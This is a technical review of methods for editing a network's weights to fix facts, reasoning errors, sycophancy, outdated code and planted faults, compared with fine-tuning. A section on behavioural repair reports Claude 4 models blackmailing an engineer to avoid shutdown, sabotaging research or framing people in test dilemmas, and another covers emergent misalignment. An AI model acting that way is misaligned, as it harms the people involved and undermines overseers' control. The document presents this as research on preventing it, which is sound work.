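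Training all the weights (last row) gave the best paraphrase scores on all three models, 9 to 16 points above LocFT-BF in the same code. But Llama lost 17 points of general ability and Mistral lost 29, while Qwen lost none on this dataset. Yang and colleagues call the damage "severe overfitting" and consider full fine-tuning too destructive to use. The paraphrase scores don't fit that description well, because a model that had merely memorised the prompts would do badly on rewordings. The damage looks more like forgetting, and the training set contained neither unrelated facts nor general text to prevent it. It is an open question how much general ability Llama and Mistral would have kept if such material had been included.

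### Damage from repeated edits

Facts usually need correcting at different times, so a useful method has to keep working over a long series of edits to the same model. Gupta and colleagues applied up to 1,000 ROME edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. At first the models slowly lost earlier edits and did slightly worse on language tasks. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit wiped out nearly all of the model's knowledge and abilities, including its ability to take new edits. These "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. Fine-tuned models lost earlier edits even faster than models edited with ROME, but they were trained on one edit at a time.

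Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that weight editing has a version of the same flaw. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits in sequence, while solving for 10,000 edits jointly left the model working. Their remedy is an update that gives the joint solution after every single edit. Without the weighting constants, it simplifies to

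$$A_{j+1} = A_j + k\,k^{\top}, \qquad W_{j+1} = W_j + (v - W_j k)\,k^{\top}A_{j+1}^{-1}$$

where k and v are the new key and value. The matrix A starts with the statistics of the old keys and then absorbs the key of every edit, so each change avoids disturbing both the original knowledge and the earlier edits. Nobody has to store the edits themselves.

Liu and colleagues also prove upper limits on the size of the weights. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, and logarithmically for methods like AlphaEdit, which take account of earlier keys. It stays constant for the new update. These limits describe the worst case, and large weights are only a plausible cause of collapse. In practice, rounding errors also build up over many updates.

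LocFT-BF made repeated passes over all 3,000 edits, while the competing methods applied them in sequence. Some of its 34-point lead may therefore come from treating the edits jointly, which this result suggests a weight editor can do too. For edits that arrive over time, Yang and colleagues propose adding each one to the accumulated set and fine-tuning again, which takes little compute but requires keeping all the edits.

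### Reasoning and the use of new facts

A broader evaluation, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to changing weights at all. It tested nine methods that change or add weights, and most collapsed under repeated edits. After 100 edits with ROME, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning scored close to zero on mathematics problems unrelated to the edits, whereas AlphaEdit left its mathematical ability almost intact.

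Ren and colleagues explain the collapse geometrically. A layer's outputs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit shifts the output by $c_k$ in direction k, its size relative to the normal variation there is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where n is the number of sample inputs and $\sigma_k$ measures their total spread in that direction. In quiet directions σ is tiny, so even a small shift dwarfs the usual signal. For ROME and MEMIT, larger values of R went along with worse editing scores. For AlphaEdit, there was no significant link. A large relative shift also does no harm if later layers ignore that direction, and Ren and colleagues present the account as a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

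They also measured portability, the ability to use a new fact in a different question, such as one that uses another name for the subject or asks about the relation in reverse. On the reasoning model, AlphaEdit reached 46% success after repeated edits but only 8% portability, compared with 4% before any edit. Another system left the weights unchanged, stored the new facts as text and put the relevant ones into the prompt. It reached 90% success and 45% portability but answered more slowly.

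The two fine-tuning methods in this evaluation, FT-L and AdaLoRA, scored zero after repeated edits. Yang and colleagues had already traced FT-L's failure to its loss function and AdaLoRA's to depth-first training. On Llama, breadth-first training raised AdaLoRA's success rate from 4% to 91%. Ren and colleagues did not test LocFT-BF, so their results don't show that it would collapse. It may well do badly on portability, though, which Yang and colleagues did not measure.

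### Whether finding a fact shows where to edit

ROME's designers chose middle layers using a technique called causal tracing. It runs a prompt normally and saves the network's internal values. It then adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, restores the saved values at one place, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

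In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to a fact work best at the layers where tracing is strongest for that fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then edited each one with ROME at several layers. The correlation between tracing strength and edit success was near zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's default layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

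Those two percentages make the case look somewhat stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of the variation presumably came from failures at the last layer, and there was little left for tracing to explain. There was more left to explain in their other experiments, which included erasing and strengthening facts, and used MEMIT as well as fine-tuning restricted to one or five layers. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

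They suggest this may be because each layer adds information to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes. They studied only short factual prompts and two fairly small models, and other ways of locating facts might predict more.

The search by Yang and colleagues is consistent with this, since training almost any part of the network could teach it the new facts. This is less surprising than it would be for an image classifier, where changing a few hundred random weights fixed little. Every part they tried contains millions of weights, enough to store a thousand new facts almost anywhere. The location still affects how well an edit carries over to paraphrases and what side effects it has, but they found good locations by trying many and measuring the results.

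## Correcting reasoning errors and behaviour in language models

A wrong fact shows up in one short answer, but a model that miscalculates discounts can make a mistake at any step of its reasoning, and a model that flatters its users may do so on any topic. Neither fault has a subject and an object that ROME could rewrite, so neuron-level repair needs another way to choose which weights to edit. Side effects are also harder to test for, because reasoning and tone affect nearly everything a model writes.

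### Switching off rows to find an error

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) switched off parts of a model and checked which errors disappeared, to find the parts that caused them. They worked on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

The model first answers a set of training questions. RESCUE treats the right answers as behaviour to protect, and another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrects the wrong ones with as few changes as possible. In one example, the model took 20% off a $200 leaf blower by subtracting $20. Gemini changed the $20 to $40 and adjusted the total, but left the rest of the solution unchanged.

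RESCUE then gives a mask value to every row of the weight matrices in the feed-forward layers. A row multiplies the layer's input by its weights and produces one number, and a closed mask sets that number to zero. All masks start open. The weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{corr}} + \lambda_{\text{clean}}\,L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_{\text{keep}}\,\bar m + L_{\text{sens}}$$

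L_corr is low when the masked model assigns high probability to the corrected solutions, and L_clean is low when it still assigns high probability to its own correct answers. The average mask value $\bar m$ mildly encourages closing rows, while L_sens discourages closing rows that the correct answers depend on. A cap limits how many rows can close in each matrix.

These losses test the model on fixed text, where every token follows a correct beginning. When the model writes freely, one early slip can spoil everything after it. RESCUE therefore refines the masks by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its own output. The masked model writes four solutions to each question. Each gets a reward r for its final answer and for its reasoning, which another language model grades. RESCUE compares each reward with the average for that question:

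$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the four rewards. It then adjusts the masks to make solutions with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. It rejects any update that does too much harm to the answers that were right before.

RESCUE then prunes the set of closed rows by reopening them in small groups, starting with the most weakly closed, and leaves them open if accuracy holds up. Finally, it removes the masks, freezes everything except the rows that were still closed, and trains those rows on the corrected solutions. Training starts from the rows' original weights, so closing rows only serves to identify which ones to train.

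### What RESCUE fixed

In the main test, Liu and colleagues repaired each model on a mixture of its GSM8K failures. They compared RESCUE with LoRA and with a version that skipped the reinforcement learning and pruning. The table gives accuracy (%) on GSM8K and average accuracy (%) over eight other benchmarks.

| | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, others | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 80 | 66.6 | 73 | 62.4 |
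| LoRA | 88 | 66.8 | 50 | 56.6 |
| First masks only | 87 | 65.0 | 73 | 60.0 |
| RESCUE | 91 | 66.6 | 77 | 61.3 |

RESCUE scored highest on GSM8K for both models, but on Qwen, LoRA came within three points and preserved the other abilities just as well. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so a lead this small might disappear with a different seed.

Part of Qwen's gain also seems to have little to do with repairing mathematics. When Liu and colleagues repaired Qwen on medical questions, its GSM8K score rose from 80% to 86%, and LoRA on the same data raised it to 85%. Medical corrections are unlikely to have fixed its arithmetic, but the medical and mathematical training data both consist of short solutions that end in a clearly marked answer. Learning that format may account for about half of the 11-point gain.

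The medical repair shows why a repair can't be judged by accuracy on the repair set. RESCUE raised Llama's accuracy on the medical repair set from 0% to 81%, while LoRA raised it to 65.5%. On the public version of the same test, Llama scored 59% before and after RESCUE, and 57% after LoRA.

To check whether the choice of rows matters, Liu and colleagues put ten random masks of the same size through the same optimisation for four groups of similar problems, two per model. With the resulting rows switched off, average accuracy was between 0% and 13.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for RESCUE. The choice clearly matters for switching rows off, but they never trained these rows, and training is the actual repair. In the fact-editing experiments by Yang and colleagues, training almost any part of a model worked. The closest test of whether the choice matters for training is the version of RESCUE without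 reinforcement learning and pruning, which trained a different selection of rows and scored four points lower on both models.

### Reworded questions and repeated repairs

Liu and colleagues also built ten sets of 100 near-identical problems, five sets per model. For each set, they took one problem the model had failed and had Gemini vary its names, numbers and setting. Switching off less than 1% of the rows raised accuracy by an average of 87 percentage points for Qwen and 75 for Llama. These figures include the problems used to find the rows.

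They then had Gemini reword the problems without changing the mathematics, and switched off the same rows as before. The average gain fell to 15 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama. When they ran RESCUE's search again on the reworded problems, for two sets per model, accuracy reached 94% to 96%. So the rows it finds depend a good deal on the wording, especially in Qwen. The failures also depended on the wording. Before any repair, Qwen got 2% of one set right in the original wording and 28% after rewording.

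Sequential repairs held up better than ROME's edits, but there were only five of them, far fewer than the hundreds of edits that broke models under ROME. After the fifth repair, average accuracy over the five sets was 91% for Qwen and 93% for Llama, and no earlier repair had lost more than eight points. Qwen's scores on the public mathematics tests did not change. Llama gained three points on GSM8K but lost six on MATH-500, a harder test. The experiment did not include LoRA.

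### LoRA as a stand-in for fine-tuning

The two small matrices that LoRA trains, B and A, limit how it can change a frozen weight matrix W:

$$W' = W + BA$$

B has r columns and A has r rows, where the rank r is a small number such as 8. One feed-forward matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has about 59 million weights, and at rank 8 LoRA trains about 147,000 numbers to change it. LoRA falls between neuron-level repair and full fine-tuning because it can change every weight in W, but only by combining r patterns.

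That restriction may prevent some damage, but it may also prevent the model from learning a correction that it would learn with full fine-tuning. It doesn't prevent forgetting altogether, as Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *HyperRepair*, which presents a method for restoring general abilities lost during LoRA training.

RESCUE also does not necessarily train fewer parameters than LoRA. For the mixed repair, it selected 1.4% of Llama's feed-forward rows, or about 14,700. Each row has at least 4,096 weights, so RESCUE trained at least 60 million parameters. LoRA at rank 8 on all the same matrices would train about 14 million.

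The LoRA baseline on Llama looks badly tuned. Training on corrected GSM8K solutions lowered the GSM8K score by 23 points, and anyone watching a validation set would have stopped much earlier or reduced the learning rate. Liu and colleagues refer readers to their code for LoRA's rank, learning rate and number of epochs, and they don't describe replaying ordinary text to protect other abilities. The drop to 50% is therefore weak evidence against fine-tuning in general. The comparison on Qwen is more informative because LoRA worked there, and the two methods had similar scores.

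### Training 3% of the neurons to reduce flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user when it shouldn't. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it in two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

O'Brien and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell sycophantic answers from others using these features. They then translated the probe's weights back into the model's own values and picked the entries that made up 20% of the total. These came to 3.2% of the neurons in the smaller model and 2.8% in the larger one. They use "neurons" to mean the values entering and leaving a feed-forward layer, not those in its wide middle. During training they set the gradients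 of all the remaining weights to zero, and added a term to the loss that penalised answers that drifted from the original model's.

The training data paired leading questions with honest answers. One question includes the claim that an expert panel has "unanimously identified" the German Die Brücke artists as Impressionists, but the paired answer is that they were Expressionists.

One baseline fine-tuned the model on synthetic examples that separate a user's opinion from the truth. Another trained only 48 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The table shows the percentage of questions in each of three sets on which each model preferred the sycophantic answer, so lower is better.

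| | 2B, language research | 2B, politics | 2B, philosophy | 9B, language research | 9B, politics | 9B, philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 91 | 50 | 90 | 99 | 74 | 99 |
| Synthetic examples | 49 | 49 | 80 | 99 | 75 | 99 |
| 48 attention heads | 90 | 50 | 90 | 99 | 74 | 99 |
| Selected neurons | 50 | 80 | 50 | 83 | 86 | 61 |

The method had a large effect where the baselines mostly had none. However, it made both models more sycophantic about politics, although O'Brien and colleagues describe the political results as an improvement. In the other tests, both models became less likely to mirror the user's position but more accepting of delusional statements.

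The smaller model's scores of 50% are also hard to interpret, because each question offers two answers and a model whose answers no longer depended on the content would score about 50% too. A test of general ability could have ruled this out, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't run one, and they warn that training so few neurons can easily cause catastrophic forgetting.

The experiment can't show that training selected neurons was better than training the whole model, because O'Brien and colleagues didn't fine-tune the whole model on the same data, and both baselines used different data. When they chose the neurons with a probe on the raw internal values instead, the pattern of results was much the same, including the worse scores on politics. The training data may have mattered more than the choice of neurons.

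### Code models with outdated knowledge

Programming libraries change after a model's training ends, but the model keeps writing code for the old version. In one case, a model kept using a setting called "loop" after a new release had removed it from a Python function. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repair such failures with a method called ASTRA and compare it with LoRA.

ASTRA receives a description of the change and one correct program. It finds every token t in the program where the right token doesn't lead its strongest rival by a safe margin. It then scores each feed-forward neuron j by how much it affects those leads:

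$$\text{score}_j = \sum_t \left|\frac{k_{j,t}\,(c_t\cdot w_j)}{s_t}\right|$$

Here $k_{j,t}$ is the neuron's activation, $w_j$ is the list of outgoing weights through which the neuron adds to the model's running total, $c_t$ is the direction that favours the right token over its rival, and $s_t$ is a scaling factor. ASTRA keeps the top neurons in the top quarter of layers and changes only their outgoing weights. On average, these neurons make up less than 1% of all feed-forward neurons.

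ASTRA computes the new weights by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation per failing token. It has to solve them together because the tokens share neurons, so fixing one shifts the others. When Gu and colleagues corrected the tokens one at a time, the success rate fell by 34 points. The equations leave out how the new weights affect later layers, so ASTRA checks the model again and repeats the calculation up to ten times.

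The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all their tests before repair, after LoRA and after ASTRA. The last column shows how the two repairs changed the model's score on unrelated code, measured by overlap with a reference solution.

| Model | Python: before / LoRA / ASTRA | Rust: before / LoRA / ASTRA | Unrelated code: LoRA / ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | 7 / 8 / 40 | 6 / 12 / 77 | −0.2% / −4.1% |
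| OpenCoder-8B | 17 / 24 / 62 | 37 / 52 / 91 | +0.1% / −0.1% |
| OxCoder-9B | 20 / 45 / 47 | 33 / 74 / 83 | −2.4% / −2.0% |

ASTRA did best in all six cases, although its two-point margin on Python with OxCoder could be due to chance. LoRA ran at rank 8 for ten training steps. It barely changed anything on the smallest model, which suggests that ten steps were too few. ASTRA stopped only when every token had a safe lead or it had used up its ten rounds. A LoRA run with the same stopping condition would have been a fairer comparison. Gu and colleagues had also tuned ASTRA's settings on an eighth of the benchmark tasks.

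ASTRA also trained on four wordings of each prompt, a form of augmentation that LoRA didn't use. This augmentation explains only a little of the gap. On a third of the tasks, ASTRA with one wording still passed 59%, against 34% for LoRA.

A larger limitation for both methods is that the test repeated the task whose solution the method had just received, leaving out only the description of the change. Passing it shows that the model can reproduce the fix from a different prompt, but not that it would use the new interface in another program, which is the purpose of the repair.

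Gu and colleagues add to the doubts about localisation. They calculated which neurons an unrestricted patch would rely on most and compared them with the neurons they had identified, using their score, as responsible for the failure. Of all the neurons on the two lists, only 15% to 20% appeared on both. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that, for facts, tracing did little to identify the best place to edit.

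Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, adapted Llama-3.1-8B to one programming language at a time. They trained only the modules that contain neurons specialised in that language, and compared this with LoRA. Performance in the other languages fell by 2.6% on average, against 7.0% with LoRA. The selective method solved more problems than LoRA in Python (46% against 42%) but fewer in JavaScript (44% against 52%). This is adaptation rather than repair, and it trains whole modules, but it suggests that restricting which weights are trained can limit forgetting.

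### When narrow training changes other behaviour

Fine-tuning can cause forgetting, which lowers a model's scores, and it can also change how the model tends to behave. A model fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow field may start giving harmful answers to ordinary questions in other fields, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven across questions. They tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly prevented it while letting the model learn the narrow task equally well.

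The training data in these experiments are deliberately harmful, whereas a repair trains on corrected answers, so the results don't mean that an ordinary repair would corrupt a model. The risk for network-level repair is that training on a narrow dataset can change a model's behaviour far outside the dataset's subject, and a test set built around the failures wouldn't reveal those changes.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, show that editing a few weights can reduce the problem. They score each weight by

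$$I(w) = w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where L is the loss on examples of the unwanted behaviour. To a first approximation, a negative score means that setting the weight to zero would make the behaviour less likely. They take the weights with the strongest negative scores, leave out any that matter for ordinary tasks and set the rest to zero.

Models that had selected weights pruned before fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports still learned the narrow behaviour, but it spread less to other topics. Pruning weights found with one subject often reduced the spread from another, but pruning random weights did not have this effect. The spread therefore seems to depend partly on a small set of shared weights.

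Limiting which weights can change may not be enough to prevent emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the problem to a few directions in a model's activations. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the identified directions from the weight gradients instead had no effect, perhaps because the model could reach the same internal state through other weight changes. Neuron-level methods that freeze most weights also restrict gradients, so freezing alone can't be assumed to stop misalignment from spreading.

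### Training on the test cases or on the reasons

The most detailed evidence on how well a behavioural repair generalises comes from Anthropic. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

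The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios like the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. This was network-level repair using augmented copies of the failures. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it reached about 1%.

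Another dataset did equally well with 1/28 as much text. In it, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should think and act, and without that step the rate was 19%.

The difference was clearer on an automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on the audit, while training on the advice dataset gave the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on scenarios like the test is risky because the test stops detecting the problem while much of it remains.

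Training on documents also carried over to the dilemmas. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories involved blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

These results suggest that broad training helps and that augmentation has limits. If a classifier fails to recognise cats in fog, training it on foggy copies of cat photographs may fix the problem. But if a failure is one symptom of a wider tendency, training on close variants of it may teach the model only how to behave in that situation. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why the other datasets worked better, and they tested only Anthropic's models.

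### How widely anyone has checked

None of the neuron-level repairs described here has been audited in that way. Liu and colleagues tested RESCUE on mathematics and eight standard benchmarks, which measure ability and almost nothing about behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested only sycophancy. Gu and colleagues checked for side effects on 32 programming problems by comparing the text of the answers, without running the code.

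Orgad and colleagues ran the broadest evaluation, with 17 benchmarks and separate tests of whether a model can recognise and explain harm. In a related experiment, they pruned weights that support harmful answers, and the models began to refuse more harmless requests, including ordinary questions about money. This side effect could easily have gone unnoticed if they had measured only accuracy.

The LoRA runs in these comparisons didn't get a wide audit either, so the missing evidence doesn't favour either family of methods. Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri, its automated auditing tool, as "only proxies for real-world misalignment", but an audit could have caught something like the rise in political sycophancy without anyone thinking to test for politics beforehand. The models that RESCUE and ASTRA repaired are open, so researchers could run the same audit on them and on properly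 fine-tuned versions.

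## Planted faults repaired by AI agents that edit weights

Arachne, ROME and RESCUE each follow a fixed procedure for choosing and changing weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported that a general-purpose language model can devise its own procedure. The model acts as an agent, using tools and deciding its own next steps. It inspects another network, runs it a limited number of times and edits the network's weights without gradient training.

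In the best-known example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The edit helped Qwen by reducing repetition, not by teaching it mathematics. When Qwen reasons at length, it tends to repeat itself, often until it runs out of tokens before answering. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, reports that the share of answers reaching the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%. Scores on school mathematics and on following instructions also rose, presumably because loops had been spoiling those answers too. Astra barely improved Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, raising its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

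Astra wrote short texts with and without repetition and used them to find a direction u in Qwen's internal values that went with looping. It then subtracted multiples of u from the output matrices of feed-forward layers:

$$W' = W - u\,c^{\top}, \qquad W'k = Wk - (c\cdot k)\,u$$

Here k is the list of neuron values entering the matrix, and c sets how much of u to subtract for each value. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, points out that this amounts to activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a model's internal values in a chosen direction. The prompt had also named looping as a possible problem, so Astra didn't have to discover it unaided.

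Other methods achieved much of the same gain with less effort. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen* (2026), the unedited model scores 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode off, which is the default. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradient training on Qwen's own correct answers to adjust between 140 and 139,750 selected weights. The training took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor. In Syed's test with the full token limit, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and the trained edits about 45.6%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, training scored 39.5% and Astra's edit 6.7%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of the trained one raised the score to 62.2% at the full limit. Syed's method is also neuron-level repair, so these comparisons do not cover training the whole network.

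### Faults with a known inverse

Nobody knows what Qwen's weights would look like without the looping, so there is no target to compare the edit with. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by planting faults in sound networks. The networks were two image classifiers (ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16), a segmentation network that labels every pixel, and a detector that draws boxes around objects.

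The faults imitate accidents that happen when someone moves a model to a new system. Images may arrive rotated or with their colour channels reversed, a converter may store weights in the wrong order, or other software may misread the outputs. The model still runs in all these cases but makes more mistakes.

The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It received the weights, a few hundred images and a budget of 50 calls to run the network, and it could not use gradients or look at the original weights. Except in the first round, it didn't know whether anything was wrong. It had to give a verdict, a diagnosis and an edit, which Li and colleagues scored on separate test images:

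$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{faulty}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{faulty}}}$$

A recovery of 1 means the edit restored the original score, and a negative value means the edit made the network worse. A recovery of 0.8 or more counted as a repair.

### Flipping a kernel back

ResNet-50 and similar networks slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. Some software flips each kernel before using it and some doesn't, so a careless conversion can leave all the kernels in a layer upside down and back to front. For a kernel of size k, with rows u and columns v counted from 0, the stored weights are

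$$W'_{u,v} = W_{k-1-u,\;k-1-v}$$

Take a kernel with invented numbers:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix}1&2&0\\0&3&-1\\0&0&4\end{bmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad W' = \begin{bmatrix}4&0&0\\-1&3&0\\0&2&1\end{bmatrix}$$

Flipping W′ again gives back W, so the edit to add is the flipped version of W′ minus W′ itself:

$$\Delta = \begin{bmatrix}-3&2&0\\1&0&-1\\0&-2&3\end{bmatrix}, \qquad W' + \Delta = W$$

Once the agent knows which layers have flipped kernels, it can compute the exact repair from the stored weights alone. The edit is easy to describe, but it can change eight of the nine weights in every flipped kernel. In one version of the fault, which affected six layers of the segmentation network, that comes to about 3 million weights.

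Diagnosis is the difficult part. ResNet-50 stores the mean and variance that each channel had during training. If the variances measured on new images first differ from the stored ones at a certain layer, the fault is probably there. In the version with six flipped layers, Li and colleagues also recalculated the stored values, which removed this clue. The agent instead found that the pattern of large and small weights inside the kernels was reversed compared with other parts of the network. It repaired all three copies but used 47 or 48 of its 50 calls on each.

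Another clue came from the mathematics of training. Li and colleagues had added 6 to the bias for "background" in the detector. With the usual loss for classification, the slope for the bias of class k is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Both sets of numbers add up to 1, so the slopes add up to 0, and plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the biases where it started, near zero. The agents found a sum of 6.03, nearly all of it in the background entry, and subtracted it.

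### 123 repairs and no false alarms

| Round | Faulty networks repaired | Faults missed | Sound networks edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, agent told of a fault | 41 of 42 | 1 | – |
| Classification, not told | 14 of 24 | 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Vision transformer, with and without extra reference data | 12 of 24 | 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Segmentation, first round | 15 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, harder faults | 11 of 18 | 0 | – |
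| Detection | 7 of 15 | 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, private weights | 8 of 9 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Segmentation, new kinds of fault | 15 of 15 | 0 | – |
| Total (183 runs) | 123 of 162 | 12 | 0 of 21 |

The success rate drops from 76% to 68% without the first round, in which the agent knew that a fault existed. No edit lowered a score by more than 0.03 points. The agent edited none of the 21 sound networks, but with a sample that small, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 13%.

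Successful repair depended almost entirely on the diagnosis. The agent repaired the fault in 115 of the 124 runs where it correctly identified the fault and its location, and in none of the runs where its diagnosis was wrong.

All twelve missed faults were in networks without usable stored statistics. The vision transformer has none, and those in the detector don't match its activations. When Li and colleagues gave the agent reference statistics for the transformer, it repaired 8 of 12 networks and missed no faults, compared with 4 repairs and 4 misses without them. The agent also tended to stop too early. In networks with both shuffled channels and a flipped kernel, it did not find the second fault in any of the 12 runs on the transformer and the segmentation network.

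The agent sometimes failed to fully repair a fault even after diagnosing it correctly. To undo a random shuffle of 256 channels, it had to work out where each channel belonged, and it succeeded only some of the time. It only partly restored the detector's reset statistics, because the original values depended on training images it didn't have.

Claude might have remembered these public networks. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found that the same model relies on its knowledge of familiar datasets when it reads weights without tools. When the class order of an image classifier was changed, the model still assigned the classes in the usual order and got them wrong. To test whether Claude's repairs depended on memory, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the segmentation network privately and shuffled its internal channels without changing its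 outputs. The agent still repaired 8 of 9 copies, so it can't have relied on remembered values, though general knowledge of such networks may have helped.

### Why the fine-tuning control is weak

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of each faulty network. The table gives the median recovery for flipped kernels.

| Network | Agent | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
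| Vision transformer | 1.00 | −0.62 |
| Segmentation | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Detector | 0.00 | −0.28 |

Fine-tuning often left the network worse than the fault had. It also damaged sound classifiers, which lost 1.9 to 13 points of accuracy.

The fine-tuning control did poorly, but it had very little data. The classifiers sort images into 1,000 classes and had 500 labelled images, so at least half the classes had no example. The segmentation network and the detector had 200 images each. None of the runs replayed the original training data. Li and colleagues also fixed the learning rate and number of epochs for each task before the agents started, and they counted runs that made a network worse, which an engineer would have discarded.

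Fine-tuning did best on segmentation, where it recovered 60% to 98% of the lost score in the first round. This may be because each segmentation image has a label for every pixel, and there are only 21 classes to learn.

The agent had the same images, so the comparison is a fair test of repair when data are scarce. It is weak evidence about network-level repair with the full training set and thousands of augmented images. Even with that much data, fine-tuning would be an odd way to fix a flipped kernel, because it would have to relearn in small steps what flipping the kernel back restores exactly.

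### An agent against a script

An ordinary program that tests for a list of known faults is a fairer comparison for the agent. Li and colleagues wrote one after the six main rounds, using what they had learned from the agent's solutions. It measures the layers to find any that look abnormal, tries repairs such as flipping kernels or swapping blocks, and keeps a repair only if it raises the score by at least one point on each half of the labelled images.

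The script repaired 30 of the 48 faulty segmentation and detection networks from those rounds, and the agent repaired 33. Neither edited a network that had no fault. The script repaired a detector with six flipped layers that the agent had failed to repair, because the script's list included flipping that whole group of layers.

Li and colleagues then planted five new kinds of fault, such as a layer with its signs reversed or kernels shifted by one position. The agent repaired all 15 networks, with a median of four calls, while the unchanged script repaired 4. They say they chose these faults to lie outside the script, and that adding five entries to its list would have fixed them. The agent is useful because nobody has to think of the faults in advance. But once an agent has found a kind of fault, it makes more sense to add it to the script, which is faster and gives the same result every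 time.

Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, found a similar tie on language models. They damaged the attention and feed-forward weights of five small models and let either an agent or a script choose among the same repair operations. The agent and the script both raised average accuracy on a word-completion task from 24.89% to 71.25%.

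The agents' main operation removes a suspicious direction from the weights, which can restore the network's behaviour without recovering the original weights. If a column of weights was (1, 2) and the damage added (3, 0), removing everything in the damaged direction leaves (0, 2), so the original 1 is lost along with the added 3.

### Planted faults and learned errors

To plant a fault, someone applies a known operation φ to good weights θ, so the stored weights are φ(θ). If φ has an inverse, the network still contains all the information needed for a perfect repair. An engineer who has the original file doesn't need an inverse, and Li and colleagues recommend comparing the original with the faulty file before trying anything else.

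An error learned in training differs from a planted fault because there is no earlier set of good weights to restore. The classifier that labels too many cats as dogs never got all of those cats right at once. No single operation scrambled its weights, and a change that corrects the cats may make it mislabel some dogs. A repair has to create new behaviour from examples that only partly define it.

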